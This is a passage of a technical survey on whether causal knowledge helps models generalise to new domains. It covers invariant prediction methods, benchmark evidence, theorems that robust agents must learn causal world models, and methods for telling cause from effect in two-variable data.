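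They also measured how much a trained model gains from adapting to a new domain with a few labelled examples. The average gain was 5.18 points across 22 results on causal tasks and 1.26 points across 11 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.023). They count this as support, because a mechanism that stays the same should make adaptation easier. But one could argue that a model that has learned such a mechanism should already do well in the new domain and so have less to gain.

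To control the causal direction, they ran an experiment with a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They randomly corrupted whichever text they had chosen as the effect, by masking, reordering or inserting words and characters. With English as the cause, unlabelled data raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text from 0 to 100, by 1.84 points for predicting ciphertext from English (the causal task) and by 38.02 points for recovering English from ciphertext (the anticausal task). The design may exaggerate this difference, because the semi-supervised method gave the network extra practice at restoring corrupted text, which is a large part of the anticausal task but not part of the causal one.

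Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption itself on six sets of translations. If the assumption holds, compressing the original text first, and then the translation given the original, should take less space than the reverse order. It did for five sets, but not for text translated from French into English. Between these two languages, starting with English took less space whichever was the original, so the measure may reflect a difference between the languages.

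### Searching for relations that stay the same

None of these studies compares a causal predictor with an ordinary one when the data change. Methods for coping with such changes often reverse Schölkopf's reasoning. If the relation between a target and its direct causes is the same in every hospital, then looking for relations that are the same in every hospital might reveal the causes.

**Invariant causal prediction**, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, uses labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals. For each subset of the features, it tests whether the distribution of the target given those features is the same in all environments. It returns only the features common to every subset that passes. If the data include all the direct causes and no environment alters the target's own mechanism, the full set of direct causes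 should pass, so any feature the method returns is very probably a cause.

In the earlier example, exposure to a virus causes severity, and severity causes temperature. If two hospitals differ in both the distribution of exposures and the quality of their thermometers, the only subset that passes the test is exposure by itself, so the method returns exposure. If only the thermometers differ, the empty subset also passes, because severity has the same distribution in both hospitals. The empty subset contains no features, so the method returns nothing. When its assumptions hold, the method rarely names a false cause, but it can miss a true one unless the environments differ in the right ways.

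Testing every subset is impractical with many features, since 30 features already have about a billion subsets. **Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, learns a representation instead. The network has a part φ that turns the input into a representation, and a part f that makes predictions from it. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give its objective and those of several rivals:

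- **Ordinary training**, or empirical risk minimisation, pools the data and minimises the total error.
- **IRM** minimises the sum of the errors across environments, on the condition that the same f is the best possible one for φ in every environment.
- **V-REx** minimises the sum of the errors plus β times their variance across environments, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the hospital example, the best weights for exposure and temperature depend on the quality of the thermometers. If φ keeps both features, no single f is best in both hospitals, so IRM has to drop temperature. V-REx favours equal errors across hospitals, so it can penalise even the true mechanism, which will have unequal errors if severity is inherently less predictable in one hospital.

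*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) shows that IRM can fail in linear models when there are too few training environments for the number of unstable features. Suppose two symptoms depend on severity with strengths 1 and 2 in one hospital, and 2 and 1 in another. Neither symptom has a stable relationship with severity, but their sum has strength 3 in both hospitals. If the noise is also the same, the sum meets IRM's invariance requirement, and IRM will use it because it improves the predictions. In a third hospital where both strengths are 1, the sum has strength 2, so the predictions are wrong. Training on more hospitals would rule out this combination, but an input with many unstable features has many such combinations.

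The problem is worse with nonlinear models. A model can behave like an invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and still rely on unstable features elsewhere. It then satisfies IRM's condition almost perfectly but fails on data far from the training distribution, where IRM was supposed to help.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), by two of IRM's inventors, introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three ways to choose between trained models. The comparison was discouraging because ordinary training, when implemented carefully, matched or beat the best published results across the data sets.

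Model selection matters because every method has settings to tune, and the obvious way to tune them is by checking accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. If a misleading feature is useful in all of those environments, models that use it score better on this check. Tuning on the test environment would solve the problem, but it requires information that nobody has in advance.

Both kinds of training did badly in a later comparison. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for environments labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, apparently the strength and direction of a misleading correlation. In the −90% environment, accuracy was 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 20.3% for V-REx. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

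Later researchers proposed explanations that don't involve causation. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that performance on a new domain depends mainly on the balance between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommend ordinary training with a penalty on complexity, tuned by leaving out one training domain at a time. Adding a penalty for instability may also make training harder, and *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) attributes some failures to the resulting extra training error.

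DomainBed's results are strong evidence against the methods it tested, but weaker evidence against Schölkopf's argument. When invariant risk minimisation (IRM) fails on photographs, nobody knows whether it failed to find the causal features or found them and they didn't help.

### Choosing the causes by hand

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) removed this ambiguity by choosing the causal features themselves. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* covers 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The inputs are tables of understandable features, such as age and education, so the researchers could consult medical and social research on what causes what.

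A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly affect the target and those where influence may run both ways. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only in the larger set, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was classed as anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of it.

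For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for changing data. They tuned each model on data from the training domain, then tested it in that domain and in a new one, such as a different population group in the diabetes task. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

**In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one**, up to statistical error. The larger causal set did better than the smaller one in both domains. Accuracy usually falls in a new domain, and in 7 tasks it fell significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had a clear advantage on this measure in just one task, hospital mortality, where the model had learned to predict the most common outcome for almost everyone.

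In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, the causal methods IRM, a version of V-REx and three related methods did not outperform a standard model using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. PC, an older algorithm, identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, which reverses the causal direction.

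In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. In two of those tasks, the anticausal features did extremely badly there when used alone. The same thing happened with temperature in the hospital example when the spread of exposures grew.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether their choice of features explained their results. They trained models on 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost no subset did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new domain improved on that task when the skill the question tested was left out of the model's inputs, although the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

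Nastl and Hardt first titled their paper *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, but changed the title to a question in the final version. There they write that their findings don't contradict the theory. They conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs, and that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

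### Why the causal features lost

According to the theory they tested, of all predictors of a given form, the one that uses the target's direct causes has the smallest worst-case error across all interventions on the features, however extreme. This assumes that the data include every direct cause and that the mechanism producing the target doesn't change. Another predictor may still do better after a mild intervention, as with the thermometers.

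Nastl and Hardt's conservative sets of causal features were also very small, with 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality and 4 of 23 for income. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features essentially always predicted the most common outcome. Such a model has learned almost nothing about the mechanism, so we can't use it to test whether the mechanism is stable.

Reddy and colleagues report accuracy in new domains for each feature set, on data sets from the same collection. The figures are percentages, averaged over five random choices of settings for each method.

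| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For four of the five methods, nearly all the improvement comes from moving from the few features that are certainly causes to the arguably causal set, and for three of them, adding the remaining features slightly reduces accuracy. Predictors restricted to the certain causes therefore clearly perform worst. However, the arguably causal set isn't purely causal, because the target may also influence some of its features.

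Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders. In their example, a state's economic policies affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If an unrecorded policy differs between states, the relation between income and food stamps differs too, even if income does affect who receives them.

A shifting confounder can even reverse an association. Suppose Y = X − 2U, where the hidden variable U is constant within each state, and X is U plus noise. Within any state, Y rises by 1 when X does. But states with a higher U have a higher average X and a lower average Y, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards if U differs enough between states. When a confounder shifts like this, it is better to learn a separate relation for each environment, or to add features that carry information about U, whether or not they cause the target.

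A shift in a hidden confounder can make non-causal features useful, but the evidence that this happened in the benchmarks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the distributions of the features and the target, and the relations between them, all differed across domains. A shift in a hidden confounder would produce this pattern, but so would separate changes in several mechanisms.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, including race and place of birth when predicting income. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden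 confounders, so Nastl and Hardt's study didn't test stable causal mechanisms.

That defends the theory but makes it less useful. To choose features, Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner, and someone building a real system would probably do much the same. If features chosen this way are often unstable, "use the causes" is poor advice. Choosing features by their measured stability might work better, but that is a different rule, and it requires data from several domains. Alternatively, the features may be genuine causes whose effects vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

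### How large a change favours causes?

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case where a model does better by using only the causal feature. The target is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s sets the strength and sign of their relation to y. They trained one model on all the features and another on x alone, both with s = 1, then tested each with s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all the features did better at s = 1, but the model with x alone did better at s = −1.

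If x and r are independent with mean 0, and the noise and b·r both have variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² with all the features and 1 + s² with x alone. Using x alone therefore gives the lower error only when s is less than 1/2.

| Strength s in the new domain | All features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

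Leaving out the other features helps only if they lose more than half their strength, whatever the variance of b·r. The same calculation applies to any feature whose relation to the target weakens, whether or not it is a cause. Here r appears in the equation that generates y, so if that equation is a structural causal model, r is also a cause.

The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's tasks may have been too mild. Nastl and Hardt suggest a related explanation, that the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. The best classifier for one domain would then be the best for all, provided the proportions depend only on the features. This can fail if the proportions depend on the target, as they did when the clinic's epidemic ended.

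Some recent results are more favourable to causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs new features for a model, using an approximate causal structure as a guide instead of a strict filter. The theory predicts that causal methods have an advantage when the inputs change but the mechanisms stay fixed. When the researchers made this kind of change, the system's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods guided by correlation. In three tests on real data from other US states and a later year, the system kept 91–95% of its original performance. In two of them, one of the rival methods did worse than a model without any constructed features. The result doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt's, because a method guided by causal structure can still keep features that aren't causes.

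*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) also reports an advantage for causal features, but it concerns the direction of computation inside a network rather than causal direction in the world. The researchers predicted whether a language model would answer correctly. Under changed conditions, the most reliable predictors were internal features that the model used to produce its answers.

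In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out when causal knowledge helps someone who has a few labelled examples from the new domain. One of their examples is a skin cancer model that will be used on people with a different skin tone. The causes of the cancer are safe to use as features. One symptom is known to look different in the new population, and another may or may not. This leaves two candidate predictors, one with the uncertain symptom and one without it. Both are trained on plentiful old data, so the new examples are only needed to choose between them.

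Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that any algorithm needs a number of new examples roughly proportional to 1/Δ to reliably do as well as the better candidate, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. Choosing between candidates whose errors differ by 0.01 takes about 50 times as many examples as when they differ by 0.5. In the linear causal models they study, large changes in the mechanisms create large differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very different from the old one.

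## Must a system that adapts to new conditions have learned what causes what?

In Nastl and Hardt's tests, restricting predictors to causal features didn't help them cope with new domains. But a system that copes with enough different changes might still have to know what causes what. For example, in the clinic after the epidemic, the same fall in fevers changed a feverish patient's chance of illness if it happened because fewer people were ill, but not if it happened because a drug was suppressing fevers. To get both cases right, a system has to treat a change in the illness differently from a change in the fever.

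Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general version of this claim.

### The theorem

A causal graph represents the decision task. It contains the environment's variables, a decision D, and a utility U, which is a number measuring how well things turned out. U depends on the decision and on some of the environment's variables, and the agent may observe some variables before deciding. An "agent" can be an ordinary image classifier, whose decision is a label and whose utility is high when the label is right. The decision must not affect any environment variable that influences U.

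The theorem covers shifts in the environment caused by local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. It also covers mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift σ has occurred and responds with a policy π_σ, without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that shift.

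Suppose the agent's regret is never more than δ:

E[U | π_σ, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy for σ, σ] − δ, for every mixture σ of local interventions

Then, for almost all such tasks, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence U, directly or indirectly. Each probability P′ in the recovered model satisfies

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

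where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with δ when δ is small. The policies of an agent with no regret therefore determine the exact graph and all its probabilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Telling the agent which shift has occurred makes its task easier, but this strengthens the result. An agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information. So the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

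### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. It requires an observer who knows the list of variables and the utility function, and who can find out what the agent would do under any shift.

Take the clinic where 10% of patients have a disease, and fever occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. An agent decides whether to keep patients in overnight, without knowing who has the disease or a fever. Suppose a night in hospital affects neither, and has these values compared with going home:

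- **Disease and fever:** +4
- **Disease but no fever:** −1
- **Fever but no disease:** 0
- **Neither:** −2

If experimenters gave everyone the disease, keeping patients in would gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 on average. If they made sure that nobody had the disease or a fever, keeping patients in would lose 2. Suppose they do the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Keeping patients in then gains 3q − 2(1 − q) on average, so a perfect agent does it only when q is above 0.4.

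The observer doesn't know the gain, but can work it out by raising q from 0 to 1 and seeing the agent's choice switch at 0.4. At that point the two options are equally good, so 0.4 × gain = 0.6 × 2, and the gain is 3. If p is the share of people given the disease who get a fever, then 4p − (1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.8. The observer can repeat this for three other interventions, each time mixing in an intervention that reverses the best choice.

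| Intervention | Mixed with | Choice switches at q = | Average gain from keeping patients in | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | Neither disease nor fever | 0.40 | 3.0 | 80% have fever |
| Disease absent | Disease and fever | 0.68 | −1.9 | 5% have fever |
| Fever present | Neither disease nor fever | 0.83 | 0.4 | 10% have the disease |
| Fever absent | Disease and fever | 0.68 | −1.9 | 10% have the disease |

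Setting the disease changes how common fever is, but setting the fever doesn't change how common the disease is. An observer who knows this can conclude that the disease causes the fever without measuring either in any patient.

With more variables, the procedure works backwards from the utility, U. It recovers the probabilities for the direct causes of U, then for the causes of those causes, and so on, using interventions that leave one unknown at a time.

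The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the result the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem", after a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Richens and Everitt point out that the 1970 theorem shows only that some optimal controller's action is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could give the same action every time. This is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

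### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. Its switching point will be between 1 − δ/Δ and 1 + δ/Δ times the correct value, where δ is the agent's maximum regret and Δ is the difference between the two options when q = 0. In the first row of the table, Δ is 2, so if δ is 0.2, the agent could switch anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44. The observer's estimate of the share of people with a fever would then be between 71% and 91% for people given the disease, and between 0% and 19% for people kept free of it.

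The disease still clearly raises the rate of fever. But if it raised the rate only from 5% to 10%, the procedure might not detect the increase with the same regret. The procedure leaves out any arrow it can't confirm, so it may miss weak causal relations but doesn't add false ones.

Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed the agent regret of up to 30% of the pre-shift difference in expected utility between its two options. The procedure still found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

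### How demanding are the assumptions?

The assumption about the range of shifts is the most demanding. The agent must have low regret under interventions on every variable that influences U, including variables it can't observe.

An agent whose model fits the clinic's records perfectly but has fever causing the disease would still make the right choice without any shift, and under three of the four interventions in the table. It would go wrong only when experimenters gave everyone the disease. It would then expect 12.5% of them to have a fever, the same rate as in the clinic as a whole, and would send them all home, losing 3 points per patient. **An agent can therefore perform well under many shifts with the causal direction backwards**, if the tests omit the shifts that would expose the error.

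This also makes the theorem less surprising than it first sounds, because it assumes an agent that already responds well to every local intervention. It is still surprising that the agent's choices in a single decision determine the causal relations among variables that nobody observes, since those choices depend only on how the utility responds.

The theorem also applies only when the best choice depends on the environment. If keeping patients in were always best, an agent could do so without knowing anything about disease or fever. The phrase "almost all" excludes finely tuned tasks, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, and so never affects the best choice. The theorem doesn't cover some kinds of shift, including new variables, a new utility function, and selection effects like the hospital that admits mainly people with fevers.

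### Agents that change their environment

The original theorem doesn't apply to robots, or to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such systems, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from agents with optimal policies. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough both to recover the full causal model and to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

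Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue many goals in one environment that stays the same. The agent sees the full state s of the environment and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal can require a sequence of up to n steps. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

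|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and an agent is at least 80% as successful as the best possible one at goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.08.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent's choice switches. The observer sets the goal of taking action a in state s a hundred times, and either reaching s′ at most r times or reaching it more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these at the start. If P is 0.3, the best choice switches when r is about 30.

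Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For longer goals, the method worked even when an agent broke the theorem's assumptions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

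A transition model contains some causal knowledge, since it describes what actions do, but it generally doesn't show which of two parts of the state at the same moment causes the other. An agent could know exactly how each drug will change a patient's disease and temperature by tomorrow without knowing whether today's disease is causing today's fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So even an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals may not have learned the causal direction that concerns Schölkopf.

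*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent do well at every goal and limits only its average regret. It also allows agents that choose at random, and treats their choices as bets. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse option a tenth of the time succeeds 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than if it always picked the better one. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet wrongly when one option is clearly better, so it must be able to tell the options apart.

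Nayebi recovers the effects of actions this way, but shows that even perfect knowledge of those effects doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. When the agent sees only part of its environment, low regret no longer determines the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same observations. The agent still needs a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different futures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out which environment they are in from their own experience, so whatever they learn about the world must be in their memory.

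### From behaviour to the inside of a network

All these results concern what an observer could work out from an agent's behaviour. A huge lookup table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the original theorem. Together, its entries would imply that disease causes fever, though no single entry would record it. A network's behaviour depends on its activations, so a network that met the conditions would have to contain the information somewhere, but it could be spread across many units in a form that no simple probe could read. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its world model, for instance to plan.

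They also think a common test for world models risks circular reasoning. In this test, researchers change an internal representation and check that the network's behaviour changes to match. In their view, expecting a consistent response to such interventions is close to assuming that the network has a causal model.

The theorems don't apply to a system that fails under many of the shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. Nastl and Hardt's predictors usually lost accuracy in new domains, and nobody tested them under interventions on every relevant variable, so the success of the models that used all the features is consistent with the theorem. A system without a causal model must do badly under some intervention, but that intervention may never occur in practice.

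The theorem also limits what a network can learn from features and labels recorded in only one place, even if the records are unlimited. If a training method could guarantee low regret under shifts in both the features and the labels, it would be possible to recover the causal direction between them from their joint distribution alone. But a model in which the features cause the labels can fit that distribution as well as one in which the labels cause the features, so no method can give this guarantee without further assumptions about how causes produce their effects.

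## When can observed data alone tell cause from effect?

Under some assumptions about how causes produce their effects, the joint distribution of two variables determines the causal direction. With more than two variables, weaker assumptions are sometimes enough.

### Why two variables are the hard case

Suppose flu and malaria both cause fever and occur independently of each other. Among patients with a fever, the two diseases are associated, because a feverish patient without malaria must have some other illness, which is often flu. If fever caused both diseases, they would be associated among patients in general and independent among patients with a fever. So if there are no hidden confounders and no effects cancel out, records of all three conditions are enough to show that flu and malaria cause fever.

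Records of only malaria and fever don't contain this evidence. The two are associated whichever causes the other, and there is no third variable to condition on. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) describes both directions as belonging to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same independences.

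Assuming that the effect is a function of the cause and independent noise can reveal the causal direction only if one also restricts the functions or the noise. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) show in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* that, without such restrictions, a model of this form always exists in both directions for continuous variables. One can build the backward model by taking all the cases with the same effect, ranking them by their cause, and using each case's percentile as the noise. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the effect is, so they are independent of it, and the effect and the percentile together determine the cause.

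Some restrictions still leave a tie. Suppose C is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and

E = 0.8C + N

where N is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. The variance of E is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The difference C − 0.8E also has variance 0.36 and is independent of E, so

C = 0.8E + M

where M has the same distribution as N. Swapping C and E leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however much data it uses.

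### Additive noise

Now suppose C is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and E = C + N, where N is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For every value of C, E has two equally likely values, one apart. In the other direction, the spread varies:

| Effect E | Possible values of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 3 |

If C were a function of E plus independent noise, the noise would need the same distribution for every value of E. But the noise would have to take a single value when E is 0 and two values when E is 1, so an additive noise model fits only in the direction from C to E.

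This example is linear, like the previous one, and is solvable because its distributions aren't Gaussian. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2009 that nonlinear functions also make the direction identifiable, except in special cases. Mooij and colleagues describe the procedure that follows from this:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and subtract its predictions from Y to get the residuals.
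2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. Choose the direction in which the residuals depend less on the input.

The second step needs a measure that detects any kind of dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, because residuals can be uncorrelated with the input and still depend on it. In the example, the best predictions of C from E = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The residuals average zero for every E, so they are uncorrelated with E, but they are 0 when E is 0 or 4 and ±0.5 otherwise.

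A curve fitted to limited data is never exactly right, and its errors can make the residuals depend on the input even in the true direction. This makes it hard to choose a threshold for rejecting a direction. Mooij and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, and comparing the two directions. They prove that, under this assumption and some technical ones, a version of the procedure finds the right direction with enough data. However, it also returns an answer when neither direction fits.

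The scale of measurement can cause exactly this. If someone records 2 to the power of E instead of E, the effect is 1 or 2 when C is 0, but 8 or 16 when C is 3. The spread now grows with C, so the noise isn't additive in either direction. **Post-nonlinear models**, which Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen studied in 2009, allow for such distortions:

E = φ(f(C) + N)

Here φ is any invertible function, such as raising 2 to a power. The direction is again identifiable, with some exceptions. Location-scale models instead let the size of the noise depend on the cause, as in E = f(C) + g(C)N. Each extension covers more real mechanisms, but if the family included every function of the cause and independent noise, both directions would always fit.

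### Mechanisms without noise

If an invertible function determines the effect exactly, the residuals are zero in both directions, so they can't show which variable is the cause. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), which Povilas Daniušis and colleagues introduced in 2010, instead assumes that the cause's distribution is independent of the function that maps cause to effect.

One version of IGCI rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and takes the one with the more even distribution as the cause. It measures unevenness by relative entropy. In the earlier example, where the causes are evenly spread and each effect is the square of its cause, this is 0 for the causes and about 0.31 for the effects, so the method chooses correctly. But the same data could have arisen in the other direction, from causes concentrated near 0 and a mechanism that takes the square root, and IGCI would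 then be wrong. It rules this case out only by assuming that a cause's distribution wouldn't happen to match the shape of the mechanism so exactly.

### Comparing regression errors

A simpler method, regression error based causal inference (RECI), puts both variables on the same scale, predicts each from the other, and chooses the direction with the smaller mean squared error. This provably works when the mechanism is nonlinear and invertible, the noise is small enough, and the cause's distribution is independent of the mechanism, as summarised in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026).

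"The same scale" can mean equal ranges or equal variances, and the choice can reverse the answer. In the example with four values of C, the best predictions have these errors:

| Scaling | Predicting E from C | Predicting C from E | Chosen cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranges equal to 1 | 0.016 | 0.021 | C |
| Both variances equal to 1 | 0.167 | 0.150 | E |

The theorem doesn't cover this case because the mechanism is linear, but nobody knows in advance whether real data meet the theorem's conditions. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) reports that RECI's accuracy on real data falls to chance if the variances are equalised instead of the ranges, or if a flexible curve replaces a crude one. The second result is especially hard to reconcile with the theorem, which concerns the best possible predictions. If better predictions remove the advantage, it probably comes from something else.

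Daniušis avoids having to choose a scale by replacing each value with its rank. The inferred causal direction then stays the same under any transformation that preserves or reverses the order of the values, such as a change of units.

### What the data cannot check

An additive noise model that fits in only one direction doesn't prove that causation runs that way. In the four-value example, E could be the cause, with a mechanism that sets C to 0 when E is 0, to 0 or 1 at random when E is 1, and so on. This mechanism would be strange, and the additive model from C to E would fit only if E had a suitable distribution. For instance, it would no longer fit if E became evenly distributed over its five values. Mooij and colleagues consider such coincidences unlikely, but they describe their principle as an empirical assumption and say they cannot quantify how likely its conclusions are.

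They also assume no confounding, feedback or selection. A confounder can produce data that fit an additive noise model perfectly. Suppose hot weather increases ice cream sales, and a thermometer records the temperature almost exactly. Sales are then a function of the thermometer reading plus independent noise, so the procedure would infer that the reading causes sales. But warming the thermometer by hand wouldn't increase sales.

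In Stienstra's simulation of 500 confounded pairs, where neither variable caused the other, his method chose each direction about half the time. The confidence of SLOPE, an established method, was no lower on these pairs than on 500 pairs with a real causal direction. Stienstra's method gave the confounded pairs much weaker scores, but this was one simulation, and a weak score can have other causes.

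### The Tübingen pairs

Researchers mostly use one benchmark to test how often these assumptions hold in the world. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are 108 pairs of real variables whose causal direction experts already know, such as the altitude and temperature of cities, or the age and height of people. When Mooij and colleagues tested the additive noise procedure on the 100 pairs then available, it chose the correct direction for 63 ± 10% of them.

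Daniušis compared eleven methods in October 2026. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them on 99 Tübingen pairs, with 95% confidence intervals, and their average accuracy on 12 other collections, which are almost entirely artificial. It uses the default versions of IGCI and RECI.

| Method | What it compares | Tübingen pairs | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRCI | Dependence of residuals, location-scale noise | 80% (71–87) | 83% |
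| QCCD | Length of the description of the data | 70% (60–78) | 78% |
| Daniušis's method | Smoothness of one variable along the other, using ranks | 68% (59–77) | 78% |
| IGCI | Evenness of the distributions | 66% (56–74) | 45% |
| RECI | Regression errors | 64% (54–72) | 43% |
| LOCI | Dependence of residuals, location-scale noise | 60% (50–69) | 86% |
| RESIT | Dependence of residuals, additive noise | 53% (43–62) | 62% |

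Success on artificial data clearly doesn't carry over to real data. LOCI was the most accurate method on the artificial collections but only slightly better than guessing on the real pairs. The result for RESIT, a version of the additive noise procedure, is consistent with guessing. GRCI's 80% is the best result, but Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, warn that GRCI requires training on the benchmark itself. In their comparison, which left out GRCI because it had no public code, 17 existing methods scored between 46% and 73%.

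Other recent results fall in a similar range, and their ranking depends on whether the pairs are weighted equally. Many pairs come from the same source, so researchers often give each of those pairs less weight. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a model trained in advance to infer causal graphs. With equal weights, the model got 76% of 102 pairs right, well ahead of competing methods. When pairs from the same source counted for less, its accuracy was 68%, slightly below that of two older methods.

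Stienstra found that published figures also tend to be too high because of how researchers obtained them. SLOPE's published accuracy of 82% covers only the pairs for which it gave an answer, and falls to 77% when it must answer for every pair. RECI's published 71% comes from choosing the type of curve after seeing the results; choosing it in advance gives about 63–65%. These figures need checking, because Stienstra's study is a preliminary working paper by one author, and an AI coding agent ran the experiments. His explanation is plausible, though, because with only about 100 pairs a few lucky choices noticeably raise accuracy.

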